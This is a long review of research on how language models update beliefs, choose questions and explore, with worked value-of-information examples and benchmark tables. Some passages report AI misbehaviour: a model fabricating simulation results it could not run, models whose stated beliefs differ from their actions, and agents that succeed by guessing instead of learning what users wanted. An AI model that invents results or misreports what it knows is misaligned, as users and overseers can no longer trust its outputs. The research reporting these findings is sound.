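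The researchers compared each model with an exact Bayesian agent that also chose its own questions or experiments. When the models answered without first working through intermediate steps, all five placed at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than the exact agent did, on both tasks. This gap combines the effects of choosing worse experiments and updating badly, but the models' beliefs also differed widely from the correct posterior for the evidence they had actually seen.

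A small version of ProteinWorld with four proteins shows a typical mistake. All four proteins were equally likely at first. One measurement was about 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two, so the correct posterior for Xylocorein is 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 64.3%. It picked the right protein but treated the evidence as favouring it by less than 2 to 1. The error would not matter for naming the most likely protein, but it could matter a lot for deciding whether to pay for another experiment.

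With reasoning, the same model gave exactly 96.7%. Reasoning brought all three models that could use it close to the correct posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact agent throughout. In 20 Questions, its beliefs stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. The models also used thousands of words of reasoning to recheck answers that were already right.

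In the hard version, the measurements depend on hidden properties in such a complicated way that no formula gives the posterior, but a computer can approximate it by simulating many random cases. The table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers to one such problem, with four equally likely proteins and two measurements.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
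|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one, so it made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. That mistake is especially harmful because no later evidence can undo it. With access to code, it wrote a correct simulation of a million cases for each protein and came within about one percentage point of every correct answer. It also matched the exact agent across the hard problems when it had code.

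Filbry and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32B and Phi-4 without reasoning, and two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B with and without reasoning. These are fairly small open-weight models, and Gemini-2.5-Pro dates from 2025, so all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The strongest models can probably do what these models did with reasoning and code, but they may not fail in the same ways.

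### When the model has to supply the probabilities

ProteinWorld gives a model every probability it needs, so the model only has to do the calculation. In most real problems, the model also has to judge how likely each hypothesis was beforehand and how strongly the evidence favours it. Wu (2026) makes a related philosophical point in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, that Bayes' rule describes how probabilities change across a set of hypotheses but not how a learner came to have those hypotheses.

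If a language model's probabilities are wrong, following Bayes' rule exactly can make its answers worse. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of getting language models to take account of evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to use a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilities did not describe the world correctly.

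Tests that compare a model's beliefs with its own estimates, as in 20 Questions, measure consistency, not accuracy. Suppose a model estimates that a strong scent and a swarm of insects each favour a rich patch by 4 to 1, and treats them as independent. From a prior of 1/2, Bayes' rule then gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the patch is rich. But if a strong scent always attracts insects, the swarm adds no information and the correct answer is 80%. A model that answered 85% would violate Bayes' rule by its own numbers but be closer to the correct answer than if it had followed the rule.

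*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier tests of six leading models, whose priors (starting probabilities) for numerical estimates were often inaccurate and overconfident. Making the models reason for longer made little difference.

Models that reason can also give new evidence too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied models that received new data while searching for good solutions to biochemical problems. Telling the models more about the problem in advance helped surprisingly little. To find out why, the researchers used the test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. The models' beliefs moved too much, and the first batch of data seemed to overwrite most of what they had believed. Later updates were closer to Bayesian. A model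 that discards its prior can be worse off for receiving free information, as the animal with the fixed rule was where rich patches were rare.

Larger models generally come closer to Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this for models that had only been through their initial training on text. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimated the Bayesian probability of guilt in historical trials at London's Old Bailey where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these estimates, and small models' beliefs less so.

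By prompting, Cheng and colleagues also got large models to follow other rules, such as moving only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. How a large model updates therefore depends partly on its instructions, so a test under one set of instructions may not predict its behaviour under another.

### The order of the evidence

An exact Bayesian reaches the same posterior whatever order independent observations arrive in, but language models often do not. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that leading models of the time violated a related requirement, that a model's prediction should not change on average if it first fills in some missing observations with its own guesses.

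Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that such violations measurably worsen a model's predictions but do not prove that the model is entirely non-Bayesian. Suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.8, and a model says 0.9 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.7 in the other. The average of its answers is correct. The penalty used in training would be 0.722 bits for that average, but the penalties for the two separate answers average 0.773 bits, so sensitivity to order adds about 0.05 bits per prediction. Chlon and colleagues traced this sensitivity to the way transformers encode the position of each word.

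The difference between orders does not always change the decision. With the payoffs from the patch example, the animal should enter whenever the probability is above 0.6, so answers of 0.9 and 0.7 lead to the same choice. But if the correct probability were 0.65 and the model gave 0.75 in one order and 0.55 in the other, the animal would stay out half the time and miss an expected gain of 2.5 units. Averaging the model's answers over several orders would prevent this but would require running the model several times.

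The order of the questions can matter too. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that one of two people was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that the person who performed it must be the doctor. When Claude was first asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave that person a 100% chance of being the doctor every time. When it was asked this last, it typically gave a 95% chance. Answering that question first made Claude's conclusion consistent with its answer, much as putting related questions in one chat made models' probabilities more coherent.

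### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Developers can also train a model to copy an exact Bayesian. Linlu Qiu and colleagues published such an experiment in *Nature Communications* in 2026, using the flight recommendations that Tsvilodub and colleagues later studied. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes five rounds in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

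The user gives each of the four features one of five weights, so there are up to 625 kinds of user. The Bayesian assistant is an exact optimiser, but its early recommendations are often wrong because one or two of the user's choices reveal little. Even so, the model trained on the assistant's recommendations matched them more often than the model trained on what users really wanted did. The original model matched them in little more than a third of cases, about the same as guessing.

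The assistant's answers are probably easier to learn from when data are limited, although a network trained on true outcomes should also learn to make Bayesian predictions if it has enough data. Suppose the evidence so far gives one flight a 60% chance of being the user's favourite. In 40% of such cases, the true answer is a different flight, for reasons the model cannot yet know. The assistant recommends the same flight every time, based only on evidence the model has also seen. The two kinds of training also have slightly different targets, because the flight most likely to be the user's favourite does not always have the highest expected payoff.

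### From behaviour to mechanism

Agreement with the assistant does not show how a model reaches its recommendation, so Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker and tested the two trained models against each.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the assistant's answers | Trained on users' true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like a Bayesian | Agreement with the assistant's best choice | 84% | 69% |
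| Represents the right beliefs | Divergence of decoded beliefs from the assistant's (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts on those beliefs | Accuracy after researchers alter the beliefs (0.5 is chance) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turns beliefs into choices by expected payoff | Agreement when an exact program chooses using the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that both models meet the first two requirements, but only the model trained on the assistant's answers meets the last two, and it meets those only partly.

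Even that model's mistakes were fairly Bayesian. When it chose the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model.

The evidence that the model acts on its beliefs is weaker. To change its recommendations, the researchers had to alter its internal activity across eight layers and more than 30 positions in the text; altering it at a single point had no effect. In the upper layers, they could still read the model's beliefs, but altering them no longer changed its recommendations, so a belief that researchers can decode is not necessarily one the model is using at that point.

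The last row of the table helps to separate errors in a model's beliefs from errors in how it uses them, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer could not fully do for doctors. Replacing the final step with an exact calculation raised agreement by only 2 percentage points for the model trained on the assistant's answers, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from its beliefs. The gain was 9 points for the other model, which suggests that it encodes useful information about the user but doesn't fully use it. However, the researchers trained the decoder on the correct beliefs, so the decoder may combine pieces of information that the model itself never combines.

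Swapping beliefs between the models supports both explanations. When the researchers inserted beliefs from the model trained on the assistant's answers into the other model, the second model's accuracy on the third test rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The model trained on the assistant's answers scored 0.77 with its own beliefs, so better beliefs closed only part of the gap. The reverse swap reduced its accuracy to 0.61.

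Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested when the model combines the evidence. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior whether it updates after every round or processes all the rounds at once. To find out which the model does, they blocked some of the paths that carry information through it. Agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when they left only the paths needed to process everything at once, and to 56% when they left only those needed to update round by round. The model therefore seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end than on updating a posterior after each round, though neither route accounts for all of its performance.

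Models' stated beliefs do not reliably match their internal activity or their actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of games, beliefs decoded from models' internal activity updated in a much more Bayesian way than their stated beliefs. Updating became less Bayesian over longer games. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' actions reflected information missing from their stated beliefs, although the gap was small for the strongest models tested. Estimates of the value of information could therefore differ depending on whether a researcher used a model's stated probabilities or its actions after each observation.

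## Tests of whether AI agents seek the information that matters

An agent can update its beliefs well and still be bad at choosing what to find out. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then guesses which one shows red most often. Presses earn nothing, so they are useful only for improving the guess.

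Suppose a player has two presses and sees red on the first. The probability that this button is the odd one rises from 25% to 37.5%. If the player then tries a different button, even another red would just make that button as likely as the first, so the press can't improve the guess. Pressing the first button again raises the chance of a correct guess to about 44%, because a green would make the player switch. In this game, the best policy is always to press the most probable button available.

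A player who does this and then guesses the most probable button is right in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment and the best language model were each right in about 61%. To find out where players went wrong, the researchers calculated how often an exact Bayesian would have guessed correctly from the evidence each player had collected. If that figure is below 67.8%, the player pressed the wrong buttons. If the player's actual score is lower still, the player also used the evidence badly.

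Eight of the models played both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced the loss from using evidence badly by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. With reasoning, several models used evidence at least as well as people did. Every model chose buttons worse than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition.

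### Facts that change a plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for facts that affect a practical decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete or outdated records. A simulated operator has the missing facts but answers only questions about particular objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The researchers adjusted the simulation to reply like the 19 people who had played the operator in 79 sessions.

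A solver scores each plan by its loss. An infeasible plan, which breaks a rule and so would not work, has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. The solver also calculates how much each missing fact matters, using a measure called regret:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

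The regret for a missing fact is the loss that the safest plan could still incur if the agent didn't know whether the fact was true. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The table lists the regret for three of the missing facts.

| Missing fact | If the agent knows only the records | If it knows all the other missing facts |
|---|---|---|
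| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

A regret of 0.141 would arise, for example, if the shortest plan were 100 kilometres without the 25-minute limit and 114.1 kilometres with it. The longer plan works either way and is at most 14.1% longer than necessary. The shorter plan has a loss of 1 if the limit applies, so the longer plan is the safest.

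Learning the limit on ride times has no value to an agent that knows only the records, because one of the shortest plans already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. Once the agent takes the other facts into account, every plan that would be shortest without the limit breaks it. An agent that considered each fact separately would therefore see no reason to ask about ride times, much as a student who has seen three red balls and one blue sees no reason to buy just one more.

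Regret measures the worst-case loss from not knowing a fact, not the expected value of learning it. If the agent thought the limit had only a 1% chance of applying, it could choose the 100-kilometre plan with an expected loss of 0.01, so learning the truth would be worth only 0.01. If it thought the chance was 50%, it would choose the longer plan, and learning the truth would be worth about 0.07. The expected value can never exceed the regret, so a fact with zero regret also has zero expected value, but the two measures may disagree about which of the other facts matters most.

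Ask2Decide includes 95 look-alikes, which are facts such as vehicle 2's return time that resemble useful ones but don't affect the best plan. An agent that understood its plan should uncover more useful facts than look-alikes. The table shows the results for the four models tested, none of which is among the very strongest of late 2026.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans infeasible | Loss with facts missing | Loss with all facts given | Useful facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered |
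|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from missing information. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. These differences are uncertain because there were 43 tasks with one run of each. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for useful facts and 30% to 53% for look-alikes. On the 17 tasks in the main group of larger problems, the models no longer favoured useful facts over look-alikes, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than 11 questions per task.

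The comparison with look-alikes is slightly unfair because the solver scores each fact using the true answer, while an agent has to choose a question before it knows the answer. Vehicle 2's return time didn't matter because it was 10:40. If 9:00 had also been possible, an exact optimiser might have asked about both vehicles.

The small number of questions is harder to excuse. The operator could send up to 15 messages, questions did not reduce the score, and the agents knew that their first plan would count. An optimiser would therefore have kept asking as long as any answer might have improved the plan, but GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions.

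An agent's final plan reveals much less about how well it asks questions, because the operator could reject a plan and the agent could then revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62 through these revisions, since a rejection shows the agent that something is wrong even if it never asked about it.

### Questions that reduce uncertainty

One way to improve an agent's questions is to calculate how much each is likely to teach it. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a procedure that does this for any language model that provides probabilities. In a game of 20 Questions, the model lists things the answer could be and discards those that conflict with earlier replies. It then proposes several questions and estimates the expected information gain of each:

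expected information gain = uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the model knew the answer to the game

Suppose the model is trying to identify a famous person. It is unsure whether the person is European (0.97 bits of uncertainty), but would be fairly sure if it knew who the person was (0.17 bits), so asking about this provides 0.80 bits of information. It is also unsure whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal (0.89 bits), but would be almost as unsure if it knew who the person was (0.88 bits), so asking about that provides only 0.01 bits.

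The researchers tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The procedure raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply asking the model for a good question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thought of a question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
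| It judged which of several proposed questions was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Highest information gain, without discarding conflicting possibilities | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| The full procedure | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The calculation helped much more than asking the model to judge which question was most informative. But it worked well only when the model's list of possibilities was consistent with the replies so far. When the list wasn't checked for this, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than it did without the calculation. Asking good questions therefore depends partly on updating well on earlier replies. Newer models may also ask better questions unaided, which would leave less room for improvement.

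Information gain suits 20 Questions because the only aim is to identify something, but it can be a poor guide to what is worth knowing for other purposes. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter. Similarly, the look-alike facts in Ask2Decide are new to the agent but don't improve its plan.

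Models also differ in which information they rate as worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang gave 11 open-weight models 142 short arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. Correlations between the models' answers were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, all the models rated an argument about multi-party political systems as worth pursuing when that was the topic. When the topic was collectivism, two of the three Llama models gave a probability of at least 97% that the same argument was worth pursuing, while the Qwen models gave a probability close to zero. No decision depended on the answers, so there is no way to tell which models were right, but an automated interviewer would ask different questions depending on the model it used. Other researchers have built agents that estimate a question's value for a particular decision.

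### When to ask

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. An agent that learns halfway through a job that the user wanted a different file format may have to redo its work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in more than 6,000 runs. They removed a piece of information from each request, then supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needed. In other runs, they supplied it at the start or not at all.

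The table covers two of the three sets of tasks and shows how often at least one of three attempts at a task succeeded. "Goal" means what the user wanted, and "input" means where to find the data.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
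| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |
| Combinations of task and model | 18 | 28 | 21 | 24 |

Gulati and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about input data remains useful until about halfway. The conclusion about goals fits the tool-use tasks, where success fell from 78% to 50% between the first two points tested. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the work is one or two actions. But in code repair, learning the goal after 90% of the work still raised success from 46% to 71%.

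The evidence about input data is also thin. Halfway through the tool-use tasks, input data raised success by only 3 percentage points, or about one case in a group of 28. Some groups were even smaller, such as the five combinations of task and model that tested missing background knowledge in these tasks.

Gulati and colleagues also write that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than none, but that is not true of code repair. In the tool-use tasks, the largest shortfalls were 40% with late information against 60% with none for background knowledge (a difference of about one case), and 25% against 33% for input data (about two cases). Still, late information can harm an agent that handles it badly. In one kind of task, the agent learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and it sometimes made rounding errors when converting the figures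 it had already written. An exact optimiser would have left the report alone if changing it was likely to make it worse.

In a separate study, three models worked on office tasks and could ask questions at any time. Each completed 100 sessions, with instructions warning that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. No model typically asked about goals within the first 10% of the work, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked early enough for questions about input data, by the researchers' standard.

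However, the 10% window comes from the tool-use tasks. In the timed experiment on office tasks, it made no clear difference when the agent learned the goal, and even agents that knew it from the start succeeded in only 20% of cases. So these sessions show that models differ greatly in how often they ask, but they don't show how much the models lost by asking late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than half as often as GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2.

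### Learning by trying

An agent can also get information by trying things. Researchers study this with bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it does not know.

Language models explore less when the names of the options suggest which is best. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models three options whose rewards averaged 75, 50 and 25 points. Scores ran from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). With random strings of characters as names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 to 0.16, while a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often scored 0.15.

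When the options were correctly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", Qwen3-32B scored 0.03 or less. When the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", it scored between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task. OLMo-3.1-32B scored as high as 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly ignored misleading names, but it scored 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and its general knowledge pointed to the wrong ones. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, though many of the differences are very large.

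Relying on names can be rational, because in most places an option called "Highest" probably is the highest. But checking them can still be worthwhile. Suppose that each option always gives the same number of points, that 50 turns remain and that the agent is 95% sure the names are correct. If they are, trying "Lowest" once loses 50 points. If "Highest" and "Lowest" are swapped, switching gains 50 points on each of the 50 turns. The expected gain from trying "Lowest" is 0.05 × 2,500 − 0.95 × 50 = 77.5 points. An optimiser would therefore try it unless it was more than 98% sure of the names.

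The models also explored much more when payoffs were negative, even when the differences between options were the same. They seem to treat a negative number as a sign that something better is available. But a single payoff of −25 is not good evidence of that without information about the range of possible payoffs.

Models can also settle on an option too early when the options' names don't hint at which is better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose one of two other agents to do a job in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it until the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. This resembles the linear learner that never returns to a neglected option.

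In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), people and models chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards equally often. People divided their choices about evenly, while models almost always began with the first option listed and rarely left it. At the most predictable settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched only 3% of the time after a choice that gave no reward. This did no harm because the options were equally good, but the same habit would be harmful if the other option improved while the model kept choosing the first.

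Training may contribute to the problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment agents discovered when they had no task to complete. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to succeed at tasks reduced the share it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. A model rewarded only for success gains little from looking at things the current task does not require.

A model's stated intention to explore may also be a poor guide to what it does. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested reasoning models on the search for good solutions to biochemical problems, and found no correlation between how strongly they said they wanted to explore and how new or rare their choices were. The correlation became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. Without it, they may have been trying to explore but unable to tell which choices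 would be informative.

### Questions from agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 real-world sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. We would expect this if it asked more when it was less certain.

When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the sessions by hand.

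Some questions that agents ask are barely attempts to learn anything. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined the logs of one programming project, in which the agent asked the human 35 structured questions. Of these, 24 included an option to stop or accept the work as it was. The largest improvements came after the human questioned the agent and the agent then took measurements it could have taken all along.

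Tests with simulated users make it easier to judge an agent's questions, because the researchers know what the user left out. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents had to find information on websites. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. A high asking rate therefore doesn't prove good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) also found that methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

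Completing a task successfully doesn't prove that an agent sought the information that matters. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents ambiguous requests to select an item on a website. The model Terra chose the right item in 23 of 28 tasks, but in 20 of those 23 it hadn't found out which item the user meant. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 successes. Evaluators who record only success can't tell whether an agent knew what the user wanted or made a lucky guess.

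An agent is not always wrong to act without asking the user a question. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, describes users who make vague requests and leave the decisions to the agent. These users may mind an interruption more than a choice they would not have made themselves.

To value a question, we also need to know what the agent would have done without the answer. Suppose it asks which of two approaches the user prefers, and a wrong choice would mean 30 minutes of extra work. The answer saves 6 minutes on average if the agent would have guessed correctly 80% of the time, but only 18 seconds if it would have guessed correctly 99% of the time. Replying may take the user longer than that. We couldn't tell the two cases apart from the question and reply in the log, because they would be the same in both.

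Developers could distinguish these cases by having the agent record its best guess before it asks, then checking how often the reply changes its choice. This would miss questions the agent should have asked but didn't. To find those, developers could look at work that users later corrected and check whether a question at the start would have prevented the mistake.

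## Using the expected value of information when behaviour follows a rule

To work out what an observation is worth to an agent that follows a rule, we need to know what it does after each possible observation and what it does when it observes nothing. Let r be the action that the rule prescribes after an observation, and let d be the agent's default, the action it takes without one. The realised value of information is

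R = E[V(r, Q)] − V(d, P)

Here P and Q are the prior and posterior calculated from the true probabilities, whatever the agent itself believes. The exact value, I, has the same form but uses the best actions, ũ and u\*, in place of r and d. Rearranging the two definitions gives

R = I − E[V(ũ, Q) − V(r, Q)] + [V(u\*, P) − V(d, P)]

The term after the minus sign is what the agent loses by responding to the observation less well than an optimiser would, and the last term is what it loses from a poor default. Neither term can be negative, so a poor response lowers the realised value and a poor default raises it.

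### A good rule and a worse cue

Take the rule "enter if the scent is strong", with half of all patches rich and a scent that is correct with probability a at both kinds of patch. The animal enters a share a of the rich patches and 1 − a of the poor ones, so it earns

1/2 × 20a − 1/2 × 30(1 − a) = 25a − 15

If the scent is right at least half the time, an optimiser earns the larger of this amount and 0, because it can always stay out. The last two columns of the table give the rule follower's gain from the scent, which depends on the follower's default.

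| Accuracy of the scent | Rule's payoff | Optimiser's payoff | Gain if the default is to stay out | Gain if the default is to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 55% | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 3.75 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

If the scent has been 80% accurate for many generations, the rule is exactly right, and natural selection would not favour anything more elaborate. Suppose a plant with a similar smell then spreads through the region and accuracy falls to 55%. An optimiser that knew this would stop entering. An animal with the inherited rule would keep entering and lose 1.25 units per patch, even though the scent is still better than chance. An animal that could learn would have some warning, because the share of poor patches among those it enters would rise from 20% to 45%.

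### Gains larger than the exact value

An animal that enters every patch by default earns −5 without the scent and 5 with it, so it gains 10 from the scent, whereas an optimiser gains only 5. A perfect scent would increase the animal's earnings by 15, but an optimiser's by only 10.

The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the gain only if the current decision is already the best one available, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* assumes. For an agent with a poor default, the bound applies to its final payoff rather than its gain. An agent can average at most 5 per patch using the 80% scent, and at most 10 using any information about the patch.

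Half of this animal's gain doesn't come from information, because it could have raised its payoff from −5 to 0 by staying out of every patch. Even a random scent, unrelated to what a patch contains, is worth 2.5 because it keeps the animal out of half the patches. The same can happen in a hospital that operates on everyone with a certain symptom but would do better to operate on nobody. Any test that sometimes comes back negative will improve the hospital's results, and evaluators could easily credit the test with the benefit of operating less.

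With these corrections, we can use the value of information to predict which rules will spread, to find agents that look too much or too little, to choose between better information and a better rule, and to design simple rules for when to look.

### Which rules will spread

Field and Bonsall argue that natural selection acts on information and the resources used to collect it together, so biologists should value them together. Suppose that the animals in a population enter every patch, and that a sense of smell would use up 7 units per patch. A variant that can smell earns 5 − 7 = −2 per patch, which is better than the −5 the others earn, so it should spread. The exact value of 5 would have suggested that the sense of smell uses up more than it gains.

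But a variant that stays out of every patch earns 0 and would replace them both. The realised value predicts whether a new variant will do better than the current one. The exact value better predicts where the population will end up, provided the better rules arise. If no animal is ever born tending to stay out, the population could keep its noses indefinitely, despite the resources they use.

These predictions also assume that selection acts on the average payoff we calculated, which may not be true when a whole generation shares the same conditions. In AI training, the reward plays the role of reproductive success and may leave out things that matter later. If the simulated users in training always state everything they want, asking them questions gains nothing, so training does not reward a model for learning to ask, however useful asking would be with real users.

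Field and Bonsall suggest that the effort of collecting information might explain why animals in some experiments stopped behaving in a Bayesian way as their environment became more complex. That is possible, but a complex environment also makes it harder to learn the prior and to find the best response. Either difficulty would lower the realised value of information even if the effort of collecting it stayed the same. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary that effort while keeping the environment the same.

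### Looking too much or too little

An analyst needs a benchmark to judge whether an agent collects the right amount of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the best possible payoff with a signal minus the best possible payoff without it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) extends this to the extra payoff a rational decision maker could get by adding one set of signals to another. If the analyst treats the agent's choices as one of the signals, the extra payoff from the other signals shows how much of their value the agent has left unused.

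For example, suppose an animal enters a patch whenever the scent is strong, and swarms of insects are a second, independent cue that is also correct 80% of the time. Someone who saw only the animal's choices could earn 5 units per patch by copying them. With both cues, the best policy is to enter only when both indicate a rich patch, which earns 5.8 units. The animal therefore misses out on 0.8 units per patch. It needs to check for insects only after a strong scent, which occurs half the time, so each check is worth 1.6 units. If a check uses more than that, the animal does better without it.

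This method detects missing information but not misuse. An animal that entered only when the scent was weak would earn −10 per patch, yet its choices would reveal the scent just as well, so the analyst would find the same 0.8 units unused. The analyst should also compare the agent's actual payoff with the benchmark, as Guiomar and colleagues did in the four-button game.

An agent can also be right to ignore information that an optimiser would want. Suppose an animal that noticed both cues would enter a patch if either indicated that it was rich. It would enter 96% of rich patches and 36% of poor ones and earn 4.2, compared with 5 from the scent alone. For this animal the insects have a realised value of −0.8, and encouraging it to look at them would lower its earnings unless its rule also changed.

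The analyst may also have left out a benefit. People in the house-price survey may have wanted the information for decisions about their own homes, in which case they were not looking too much.

### Better information or a better rule

When doctors are slow to adopt a treatment, health economists have to choose between improving the information and improving how doctors use it. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 studies of this problem in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*. The most common approach comes from Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, who compare the four combinations of current or perfect information with current or perfect use of it.

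In the patch example, suppose a timid animal enters only 40% of the patches with a strong scent and none of the others. The table shows its payoff per patch in the four situations.

| | Enters 40% of strongly scented patches | Enters all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Scent correct 80% of the time | 2 | 5 |
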